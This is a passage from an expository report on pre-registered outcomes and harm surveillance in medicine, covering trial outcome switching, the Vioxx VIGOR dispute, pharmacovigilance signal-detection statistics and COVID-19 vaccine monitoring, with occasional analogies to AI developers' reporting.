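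In 46 of the 147 adequately registered trials (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in only 23 of those trials, and in 19 it did. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) later reviewed 27 such audits in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. In the eight audits that examined this question, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see everything a trial had measured.

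Audits since then have found broadly similar rates. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) covers a random sample of trials from across medicine. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) covers trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) covers trials in transfusion medicine.

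| Audit | Trials compared | Trials whose primary outcome differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues, 2009 | 147 | 31% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2015 | 27 earlier audits | 31% (median) |
| *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 2019 | 389 | 33% |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 2024 | 285 | 27% |
| *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, 2026 | 45 | 18% |

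The audits cover different specialties and count different things, so the last column can't be read as a steady improvement. In the 2019 audit, the most common change was omitting a registered primary outcome, which happened in 66 of the 130 trials with a change. In the 2024 audit, it was measuring the registered outcome at a different time. Some of these changes are worse than others, which the percentages don't show.

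The transfusion medicine audit that found 18% also used a more lenient test, because it compared each paper with the *last* version of the registry entry. If researchers had edited the entry during the trial and then published what it now said, the paper and the entry would match. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) looked for such edits in 54 trials. It used the registry's record of changes to compare the earliest version of each entry with the most recent one, then checked whether the published papers disclosed the differences. Zhu compared successive safety frameworks in a similar way, but had to reconstruct the old versions, whereas a trial registry keeps them.

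Researchers keep to their registered secondary outcomes much less closely than to their primary ones. In the transfusion audit, the secondary outcomes differed from those registered in 30 of the 45 trials. An AI developer that reports one headline metric and thirty lesser ones might expect the same pattern, with most of the unannounced changes among the lesser metrics.

### What happened when someone complained

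Most audits count discrepancies years after publication, when nobody will correct the papers. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to get papers corrected as they appeared. Over six weeks in late 2015, the team checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its protocol, or against its registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was publicly available. They wrote to the journal whenever they found a discrepancy.

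The auditors counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, but 58 of the 67 trials still needed a correction letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, over five per trial, without identifying them as new. Only 14% of added outcomes were disclosed as additions.

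The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, the reporting guideline that requires authors to disclose such changes, but the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It also said that it lacked the space to print every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes the five journals published.

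Some of the editors' objections are stronger. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues found one trial whose two registry entries and protocol each listed a different set of planned outcomes. They argue that this shows the plan was badly specified, and that readers should be told about that too. They used registry entries instead of protocols for the five *Annals* trials because none had a public protocol dating from before the trial began.

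*Annals* also maintained that the discrepancies did not change the trials' conclusions. *COMPare* can't show whether that is true, because it deliberately did not judge whether a switch misled anyone. It also covers only five prestigious journals, and editors may have treated a coordinated campaign differently from a single letter. But its coding held up well. All of it was shared publicly, and critics with a strong motive to find mistakes found two errors among 756 discrepancies.

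The *New England Journal* had suggested that any interested reader could compare the documents, but checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, and few readers have that much time for each paper. When the journal's own editors disputed one letter, they confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. As Bovens would have expected, publishing the plans was not enough to hold anyone accountable, because the organisations that could demand corrections mostly declined to do so.

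### How trials change course legitimately

During a trial, researchers may learn that an outcome is impractical or that a patient group faces unexpected danger, and they can then amend the protocol. Under the CONSORT guidelines, they should report any change made after the trial began and give the reasons. If the amendment is dated, readers can see whether the researchers could have known the results when they made it. Goldacre and colleagues reported such changes in their own study, naming two measures that were not in the original plan and explaining why they had added them.

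Someone has to watch a trial's interim results for harm, but the researchers shouldn't learn which treatment is doing better. Large trials therefore appoint an independent *data monitoring committee*, usually of outside doctors and statisticians, who may see the results by treatment group while the trial is running. At planned looks, the committee uses part of the trial's error budget and can recommend that the trial stop. Stopping early can leave data that nobody can reliably interpret, which is why Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticised the way researchers ended a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

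Researchers can also write the changes into the protocol in advance. In an adaptive design, they might drop the weaker of two doses halfway through, or recruit more patients if results vary more than expected. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) endorsed a draft guideline on such designs, E20 *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), and opened it for comment. FDA issued its own copy that September, marked "not for implementation". The guideline was still a draft in February 2026, when Eglovitch reported on the comments in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). Companies broadly praised the draft but objected that they would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. Whether that burden is fair depends on how much harm a badly planned adaptation can do, which regulators seem to think is considerable.

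These three routes differ in how well they handle unexpected events. An adaptive design allows only changes that someone thought of beforehand. A monitoring committee can react to something nobody predicted, and its members have no stake in the drug. An amendment can change almost anything but requires a public explanation. The shop's developer could use all three, but it would need to find outsiders for the monitoring committee.

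### Fixed outcomes and an open record of harm

A trial's protocol fixes what will count as success, but it doesn't limit which harms doctors record. An *adverse event* is any medical problem that a participant develops during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Doctors report serious adverse events even if the protocol doesn't mention them, so trials combine a pre-committed plan with a form of open search.

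Such a record helped reveal the risks of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. In a trial of whether the drug prevented bowel polyps, doctors reported serious adverse events as they occurred. An outside committee then reviewed those that might involve blood clots, without knowing which patients were taking the drug. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported 46 confirmed events among patients on rofecoxib and 26 among those on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, so rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk. The difference appeared only after 18 months, so a trial that ended before then would have missed it. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

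Doctors had recorded a similar warning four years earlier in the VIGOR trial. The dispute over how that warning was reported is the hardest case for anyone who wants to commit to an analysis in advance.

### The VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's drug rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, and patients who took it had about half as many serious stomach and upper bowel problems as those on naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the result in November 2000.

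The paper also reported fewer heart attacks with naproxen than with rofecoxib, at 0.1% against 0.4%, a relative risk of 0.2. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that this reversed the comparison used for stomach problems, where the paper gave the risk of rofecoxib relative to naproxen. Reported that way, the heart attack figure would have been a fourfold to fivefold increase with rofecoxib. Its authors suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. An FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this, and the polyp trial, which compared rofecoxib with placebo, later showed an excess that naproxen could not explain.

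The paper omitted three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), published the figures with and without these heart attacks. The brackets in the table give the range of risks compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk with rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
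| All patients, as submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, as submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

According to the editors, a Merck memorandum showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks by July 2000, over four months before publication and early enough to include them. The editors wrote that the omission understated the risk and supported a misleading claim that the danger differed between patients who needed aspirin for their hearts and those who didn't. They also said someone had deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submission.

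The authors who did not work for Merck refused to issue a correction. They replied that the three heart attacks happened after a pre-specified cut-off date for cardiovascular events, and that adding them would not have appreciably changed the results. One of them, Thomas Schnitzer, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that setting a trial's end date beforehand was a cardinal rule: "You don't change the rules later." He considered a fourfold and a fivefold risk essentially the same, and said the deleted table had been empty.

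Schnitzer has a point about the overall risk. The ranges for 4.25 and 5.00 overlap almost entirely, and either figure should have alarmed a careful reader. The omission mattered more for the claim about aspirin, because all three missing patients were in the supposedly safer group.

The cut-off date is harder to defend. The trial kept counting stomach problems after it stopped counting heart attacks, for about a month according to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, or about two weeks in Schnitzer's recollection. The lead author, Claire Bombardier, told CMAJ that Merck chose the earlier date before the three heart attacks occurred, so that it could review the heart cases in time. Schnitzer said that the monitoring board chose it. Both accounts place the decision during the trial, after the board had become concerned about the heart, so the date was "pre-specified" before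 the three heart attacks but apparently not before the trial began. The journal's editors called the arrangement "untenable" and said that nobody had told them about the two dates.

They also rejected the idea that a plan can justify silence about harm, telling Pharmaceutical Executive that authors must report even unanticipated adverse events if these are clinically relevant. That seems right, and the authors could have done so without breaking the plan. They could have kept the main analysis and added a sentence reporting that three more patients on rofecoxib had suffered heart attacks after the cut-off.

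The open record had worked, in that doctors reported the heart attacks and the monitoring board noticed a trend. The board didn't tell the trial's steering committee because it was not recommending a stop and did not want to reveal who was on which drug. The FDA posted the fuller figures publicly in February 2001, but the journal waited nearly five years to act. James Wright, a critic who was also a paid expert for law firms suing Merck, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted at once. An AI developer would make a comparable mistake if it closed its quarterly figures on a Friday, learned of serious failures the following Monday, and published a month later without mentioning them.

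### Does fixing the analysis make research better?

Psychologists adopted registration from medicine in the 2010s, usually calling it *preregistration*, and have argued about it since. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues doubt that it improves research in the way that matters most. A statistical test is informative only if the quantity it tests follows from a good theory, and writing the test down beforehand does not improve a poor theory. For example, registering the shop's refund metric would not have made it count the refunds the assistant never issued.

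In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Devezer and colleagues argue that testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it can be valid if the calculation accounts for the selection. Reformers often say that researchers must never do this. Devezer and colleagues also argue that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound inference. Suppose the shop normally receives an average of five complaints of a certain type a week, with random variation, and an employee investigates only when there are at least eleven. A count of eleven in an investigated week is no evidence that something has changed, because every investigated week has at least eleven. But a count of fifteen or more would occur by chance in under 2% of those weeks, so it would be evidence even though the same data prompted the investigation. Devezer and colleagues also object to treating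 exploration as a lesser activity that needs confirmation to be worthwhile.

This calculation works only because the employee's rule is known. Most open-ended searches have no such rule, and people who reconstruct one afterwards may do so in their own favour. A written plan is one way to know the rule, and testing on fresh data removes the need to know it. Devezer and colleagues' argument therefore weakens the case for requiring preregistration universally more than the case for using it in monitoring.

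Defenders of preregistration mostly accept that exploration is essential. Nosek and colleagues, in *The preregistration revolution* (2018), say its purpose is to help readers distinguish predictions from explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019), Nosek and a different group of colleagues treat planning as a skill that improves with practice and expect researchers to depart from their plans, provided they report it. This answers the worry that a plan will suppress exploration, but it doesn't really answer Szollosi and colleagues, since a researcher can be open about a useless measure. The audits don't answer them either, because they check whether researchers reported what they had promised, not whether it was worth measuring.

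In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens judges whether a departure from a plan is justified by its effect on the test's *severity*, roughly how likely the test was to prove a claim wrong if it is wrong. Switching to whichever outcome succeeded makes a test less severe. But researchers may also depart from a plan because of an unforeseen event, a mistake in the plan or a false assumption behind it, and such changes can leave the test as severe as before or make its conclusion more valid. Lakens asks researchers to report each deviation and assess its effect on the test.

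By that standard, extending VIGOR's count of heart attacks to the date on which the trial stopped counting stomach problems would have been a good deviation. The trial was already using that date, so nobody could have claimed it was picked to make rofecoxib look dangerous, and the claim that the drug was safe would have faced a harder test.

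## How drug regulators search for harms nobody predicted

A clinical trial's open record of harms covers only the trial's patients, and only while the trial lasts. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it in trials. There is a 26% chance that it will cause at least one case among them, and a single case would prove little, since people also develop liver failure for other reasons. Some harms, such as rofecoxib's heart risk, take longer to appear than many trials last. Trials have also excluded vulnerable groups such as elderly people (BMJ editorial, *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*).

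Regulators keep looking for harms once a drug is on sale. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, used a language model to extract the side effects listed in successive versions of the official product information for EU medicines. Of these entries, 25.5% first appeared after the drug had gone on sale.

### Collecting suspicions

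A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs. In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in West Germany, independently linked the malformations to the drug. Most countries had no central office that collected reports of suspected side effects, so a doctor who saw one or two cases had little chance of learning about the others. Britain set up its "Yellow Card" scheme to collect such reports in 1964, and the World Health Organization started an international programme in 1968.

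These schemes rely on *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report illnesses they suspect a drug has caused. They don't have to prove that the drug was the cause, and usually couldn't. In the European Union, a report goes to the national medicines authority or the drug's manufacturer, which forwards it to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database covers nearly 17.9 million cases and received nearly 1.8 million reports on marketed drugs in 2025.

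The database stores each illness under a term from a standard medical dictionary so that a computer can count similar cases. The coding can also separate cases that belong together. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) notes that "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema", two terms for swelling around the eye, are far apart in the dictionary's hierarchy. If four doctors report the same reaction, two using each term, a computer that counts the terms separately finds two pairs of cases instead of a group of four.

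### Screening for unusual combinations

Nobody can study 1.8 million reports a year closely, so regulators use statistics to decide where to look. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one of the simplest methods, using British Yellow Card data. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares how large a share of a drug's reports concern a particular illness with the same share for other drugs. Suppose the database contains these reports:

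| | Liver failure | Other illnesses | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 400 | 199,600 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the drug's reports and 0.2% of the reports on other drugs, so

PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (400 ÷ 200,000) = 10.

A close relative, the *reporting odds ratio*, divides liver failure reports by reports of other illnesses in each row:

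ROR = (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (400 ÷ 199,600) ≈ 10.2.

The two are almost equal because liver failure is a small share of the reports in both rows. The table's orientation matters when checking the PRR formula. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) prints it with rows and columns exchanged, which gives 9.7 for the same data.

Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the illness were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value just under 5%. In the example, chi-squared is about 155, so the drug easily qualifies. Another common rule requires three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. Here the interval runs from 6.4 to 15.6.

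Such a rule fixes the threshold without specifying the harm. The computer applies the same test to liver failure, hair loss and every other term in the dictionary, for every drug, so regulators can commit to the rule beforehand and still search for harms they did not predict. Because the computer tests so many combinations, it produces a large number of alerts, some of them due to chance.

Many alerts also concern things doctors already know. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 alerts. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% were probably symptoms of the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 alerts, needed further evaluation.

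### When there are only a few reports

A ratio of 10 is much weaker evidence when it comes from one report than from many. Suppose a drug has a single report of a rare illness when regulators would expect 0.1. A second report, perhaps from a doctor who misdiagnosed the patient, would double the ratio to 20.

Many regulators deal with this by *shrinkage*, which pulls a ratio towards 1, the value for no association, and pulls hardest when there are few reports. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed number *O* and the expected number *E*:

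shrunk ratio = (*O* + 0.5) ÷ (*E* + 0.5).

This is a Bayesian method, meaning that it combines the data with a prior assumption, here that the true ratio is somewhere around 1. That assumption carries as much weight as half an expected report. The method also gives a lower limit, which the true ratio exceeds with 97.5% probability if the assumptions hold. A regulator can choose to raise an alert only when this limit is above 1.

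| Reports observed | Reports expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

With this correction, called shrinkage, a single report raises no alert, three reports barely raise one, and 100 reports are hardly affected. The FDA's main method also uses shrinkage, but it estimates how much to apply from the whole database. Shrinkage reduces false alarms but somewhat delays the detection of real side effects, because they also start with one or two reports.

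### What the ratio leaves out

The database doesn't record how many people took each drug. If 10,000 people used the drug in the example, 20 liver failures would mean a risk of 1 in 500. If 10 million did, the risk would be 1 in 500,000. The PRR could be 10 in either case, so a doctor can't use it to judge how dangerous the drug is. The shop from the earlier sections doesn't have this problem, because it knows how many conversations its assistant has had.

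Doctors and patients also report only a small part of the harm that occurs. If they underreport all drugs and illnesses equally, the PRR stays the same, but there may be too few reports to meet the minimum. With a tenth as many reports of everything, the drug would have 2 liver failures in 100 reports and the other drugs 40 in 20,000. The PRR would still be 10, but the drug would have only two of the required three reports.

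Uneven reporting is a worse problem. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage, regulatory action and public awareness among the factors that distort the figures. Suppose a newspaper article about the drug prompts doctors to send in 40 old cases of liver failure that they had not thought worth reporting. The PRR jumps from 10 to about 29, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

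The comparison with other drugs can also hide a harm. If another medicine enters the database with 10,000 reports, 2,000 of them liver failure, the share for "all other drugs" rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, and the first drug's PRR falls to 1.75, below the threshold. Even without that medicine, the PRR would fall if the first drug caused a lot of nausea. With 9,000 extra reports of nausea, liver failure would make up only 0.2% of the drug's reports. The PRR would be 1, and the alert for liver failure would disappear even though the drug had harmed more people.

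### Tests against side effects that regulators later recognised

Researchers test these screens by running them on old data to see whether they would have flagged side effects before regulators added them to a drug's label. The test should use only reports from before the label change, since a new warning may prompt doctors to report the side effect.

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tests a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) screen on 405 important side effects that regulators added to product information between 2003 and 2007. The screen would have flagged 217 (54%) before the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 within the study period. EMA concluded that regulators should use the screen in addition to their established methods, which seems right because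 the screen was often earlier but missed many side effects.

Earlier warning takes extra work, because the screen produced 1,561 alerts that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each side effect caught early. The average gain was about four months of earlier warning per evaluation. That is worthwhile if the side effect is liver failure and an evaluation takes a few days, but the study can't establish how quickly regulators would have acted on weak early evidence.

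Haguinet and colleagues ran a more recent test on reports to the FDA about 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. The usual Bayesian screen caught 50.1% of later-recognised side effects before the label change, and 16.1% of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts would probably be lower for drugs in general, because the study included only drugs whose labels had gained new safety information within two years of launch.

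When a drug and an illness had appeared together in at most three reports, the usual screen caught 10.9% of the real side effects. Haguinet and colleagues tested a version that also counted reports of medically similar illnesses as partial evidence. It caught 26.0% of these rarely reported side effects, and a slightly higher share of its alerts were correct. Over the whole dataset, it caught more side effects than the usual screen, and caught them more than five months earlier on average, but it also raised more false alarms. Haguinet and colleagues also cite a comparison across several databases in which the choice of threshold affected performance more than the choice of formula. A regulator's choice of screen therefore depends mostly on how many false alarms its staff can handle.

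Earlier detection is harder. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) tested the FDA's main method on 62 side effects added to labels in 2013 and 75 combinations of drug and illness with no known link. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the method scored 0.77 using data up to about a year before the label changes, and 0.70 using data up to about five years before. The FDA would already have been aware of possible side effects for part of that time, because its internal investigations can begin up to two years before a label changes.

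All these tests assume the label is correct and complete, which isn't quite true. The FDA can add a side effect on "reasonable evidence" of a causal link, without definite proof. The reports being screened may also have led to the label change, in which case the screen gets credit for agreeing with a decision that its own data helped produce. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports. But an alert for a real side effect that nobody has yet recognised counts as a false alarm. The percentages are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how often any of them is right.

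### From an alert to a decision

After an alert, reviewers read the cases. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) tells them to remove duplicates and check whether the product information already mentions the problem. They then look for evidence that the drug did or did not cause the illness, such as whether the illness began after the patient started treatment, improved when the patient stopped, and returned when the patient took the drug again. They also consider other possible causes, whether higher doses led to more harm, and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism.

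A reviewer reading the 20 liver failure reports might find that three describe the same patient and six others concern people who already had hepatitis. The remaining cases could still be alarming if most of the patients had been healthy and fell ill within a month of their first dose. A reviewer can also take a single well-documented case seriously even if the PRR is unremarkable.

In the EU, a signal that passes this review goes to a senior assessor, who should decide within 30 days whether EMA's safety committee needs to examine it. If so, EMA calls it a "confirmed signal". The name is misleading, because EMA says this step does not establish that the drug caused the illness. It also isn't confirmation in this report's sense, because nobody has yet tested the suspicion on fresh data. The committee then assesses all the available evidence. It may recommend a new warning, further study or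 continued monitoring, and in serious cases regulators can restrict a drug or take it off the market.

Few alerts reach EMA's safety committee. In 2025, EMA's own staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, while the committee took up 60, 33 from EMA and 27 from member states. About 85% of the 60 drew at least partly on EudraVigilance data. Of the 71 signals the committee assessed in 2024, 32 led to changes in product information and 14 to a recommendation of routine monitoring, according to Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS).

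The trade publication Citeline reports that the EU system assessed 26,000 potential signals in the first six years of its drug safety committee, which issued 453 recommendations in that time. In the United States, *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) examined the signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. Of the 413 that the FDA had resolved by the end of 2021, 322 led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change.

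| Where the count begins | Signals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Potential signals in the EU, over six years | 26,000 | 453 recommendations (1.7%) |
| Signals assessed by the EU committee, 2024 | 71 | 32 changes to product information (45%) |
| Signals published by the FDA, 2008–2019, and since resolved | 413 | 322 regulatory actions (78%) |

We can't tell much from these figures about whether American regulators act more readily than European ones, because the FDA publishes a signal only after its staff have discarded most of the noise, whereas the first row includes it. An AI developer reporting that 78% of its signals led to a fix would likewise need to state at what stage it began counting them.

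The FDA sometimes acts on safety signals without public, independent evidence to support the action. Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 82 signals in detail and found relevant published research for 57 of those that had been resolved. At least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of these 57 cases. The FDA also has its own system, Sentinel, for checking suspicions against insurance claims and other health data. The researchers found relevant public Sentinel assessments for four signals, and none supported the action taken. They suggest that the FDA either relied on unpublished evidence or should have investigated more thoroughly.

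The FDA may have been right even when a study does not support its decision, since the study may be too small to detect a rare side effect. It also makes sense to demand less proof for a warning on a label than for a ban, because an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one. But unnecessary warnings can still do harm, because patients may refuse a useful drug, and a label with fifty side effects makes the five important ones harder to notice. Regulators who act before a harm is confirmed should at least seek confirmation afterward.

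### Commitments to keep looking

Regulators don't specify in advance which harms they are looking for, but much of their procedure is fixed. The EU has appointed a member state to monitor the reports for each of 1,695 active substances in nationally authorised medicines. The 30-day limit for deciding on a signal applies whatever the side effect is. In the United States, a 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a list of potential signals every quarter, so outsiders can learn of a suspicion before the agency has resolved it.

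To get a new drug approved in the EU, a company must submit a *risk management plan*, which sets out what the company knows about the drug's safety and how it will learn more. The plan lists important identified risks, for which there is good evidence, and important potential risks, which someone suspects but has not established. It also lists missing information, such as how the drug affects pregnant women if none took part in the trials. The company and the regulator then agree on studies to address the gaps and on dates for the results.

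The plan for the drug in the example might have listed liver failure as a potential risk or omitted it. If the safety committee concludes from the 20 reports that the drug probably causes liver failure, the company can add it to the identified risks and agree to study how often it happens. This is a planned adaptation, but a more flexible one than an adaptive clinical trial allows. The rules specify who reviews the evidence and who can demand a change, so the plan can be updated to cover a harm that nobody had thought of when the company wrote it.

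The section on missing information would also be useful to AI developers. A drug company that writes "we have no data on pregnant women" doesn't predict a particular harm, but it tells the regulator where unexpected harms might appear and can commit to looking for them there. The shop could do the same for customers who write in a language it never tested the assistant in.

Companies often finish these promised studies late, and some studies never start. The regulator loses much of its leverage once it has approved the drug, because withdrawing it over a late study would also hurt the patients who benefit. Deadlines for individual reports are much easier to check. In December 2025, EMA began sending companies, trial sponsors and national authorities automatic notices showing whether they had submitted their reports on time.

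## Fixed outcome lists and open search in COVID-19 vaccine surveillance

Spontaneous reports can raise a suspicion about a drug, but they don't show how large the risk is. For vaccines, US officials can also use the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) to help measure it. The VSD is a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and health organisations with about 12.5 million members, or 4% of the US population. The organisations' electronic records show who received which vaccine, on what day, and what doctors diagnosed afterwards.

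During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) tested a fixed list of illnesses every week and also searched the same records for illnesses not on the list. Meanwhile, doctors and patients reported suspected side effects of the vaccines to VAERS, the national system for spontaneous reports. The campaign therefore allows a close comparison between a pre-committed plan and open search.

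### Rapid cycle analysis

CDC calls the weekly tests *rapid cycle analysis*. Klein (2023) explains in *Rapid Generation of Vaccine Safety Evidence During COVID-19* that they work best for serious illnesses that are clearly defined in medical records and begin within days or weeks of vaccination. The researchers started with 21 outcomes. Some, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis), came from earlier vaccine studies. Others, such as strokes, were possible complications of COVID-19. Still others, such as Bell's palsy (facial paralysis), had occurred unevenly between the groups in the vaccine trials.

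The researchers then needed a comparison group, and unvaccinated people make a poor one. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Work Group* (Markowitz, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) cites a VSD analysis in which the risk of dying from something other than COVID-19 was 0.41 times as high after a first Pfizer dose as without vaccination. A vaccine can hardly prevent most of those deaths, so the risk was probably lower because people close to death often don't get vaccinated.

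Rapid cycle analysis therefore compared vaccinated people with each other. The researchers compared the number of cases on days 1 to 21 after a dose (the risk period) with the number on days 22 to 42 (the comparison period). They matched people by calendar day, age group, sex, ethnicity and health plan. If someone fell ill on 3 June, for example, they could compare a person vaccinated on 30 May, who was in the risk period that day, with a similar person vaccinated on 3 May, who was in the comparison period. This removes the effect of seasons and much of the difference between people who were eager to be vaccinated and people who were reluctant. But a harm that continued evenly for six weeks would raise both counts equally, so the comparison would not detect it.

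An outcome became a signal if its one-sided p-value fell below 0.48%, a limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm for any one outcome under 5% across two years of weekly tests. The limit does not correct for the number of outcomes. The researchers tested 19 of the eventual 23, and a Bonferroni correction for 19 outcomes would require a limit of 0.26% even if each outcome were tested only once. For the other four, including anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, they only counted cases.

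*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) covers the first six months of surveillance, from 14 December 2020 to 26 June 2021. In that time, 6.2 million people received 11.8 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA). No outcome met the rule for a signal. Strokes from a blocked artery, for example, occurred at a rate of 1,612 per million person-years in the risk period and 1,781 in the comparison period, an adjusted rate ratio of 0.97. Anaphylaxis followed about five doses in a million. For many rarer outcomes the confidence intervals were wide, so the lack of a signal was only weak evidence that the vaccines did not raise their risk.

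### The sequential test

Earlier vaccine surveillance mostly used a different test, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near-real-time systems and found that 44% used a Poisson version, which models counts of rare events, and 24% used a binomial version. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes how VSD researchers introduced the test in their first near-real-time study, of a meningitis vaccine for adolescents.

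Suppose analysts expect *m* cases if the vaccine is harmless, and observe *c*. The increase in risk that fits the data best is *c*/*m*. The test asks how much more probable the observed count is with that increase than with no increase. Under the Poisson distribution, the ratio of the two probabilities is (*c*/*m*)^*c* × e^−(*c* − *m*), and its logarithm is the test statistic:

*c* ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*) when *c* exceeds *m*, and 0 otherwise.

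With 10 cases observed and 4 expected, this gives 10 × 0.916 − 6 = 3.16. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by 2.5, a count of 10 is about 24 times as probable as it would be if the vaccine had no effect on the risk.

Before surveillance starts, analysts compute the critical value that the test statistic must exceed to raise a signal. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, this value depends on the type of model, the acceptable false-alarm risk, the number of looks at the data and the amount of data expected at each. Analysts calculate how often the statistic for a harmless vaccine would exceed a given value at any point in the planned surveillance, and choose the value at which this happens 5% of the time.

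Kulldorff and Silva's *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* gives tables of exact critical values. For continuous monitoring that ends once 10 cases would be expected, the test statistic must reach about 3.47 to signal. Ten cases against 4 expected would therefore not be a signal, although a single planned test would give a p-value of 0.8%. An eleventh case would bring the statistic to 4.13 and trigger a signal. A single case would also trigger one if it came when only 0.01 were expected. Analysts can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of cases before a signal, so that isolated early cases don't use up the allowed false-alarm risk. Kulldorff and Silva found that this can make the test both more powerful and faster for the same false-alarm risk.

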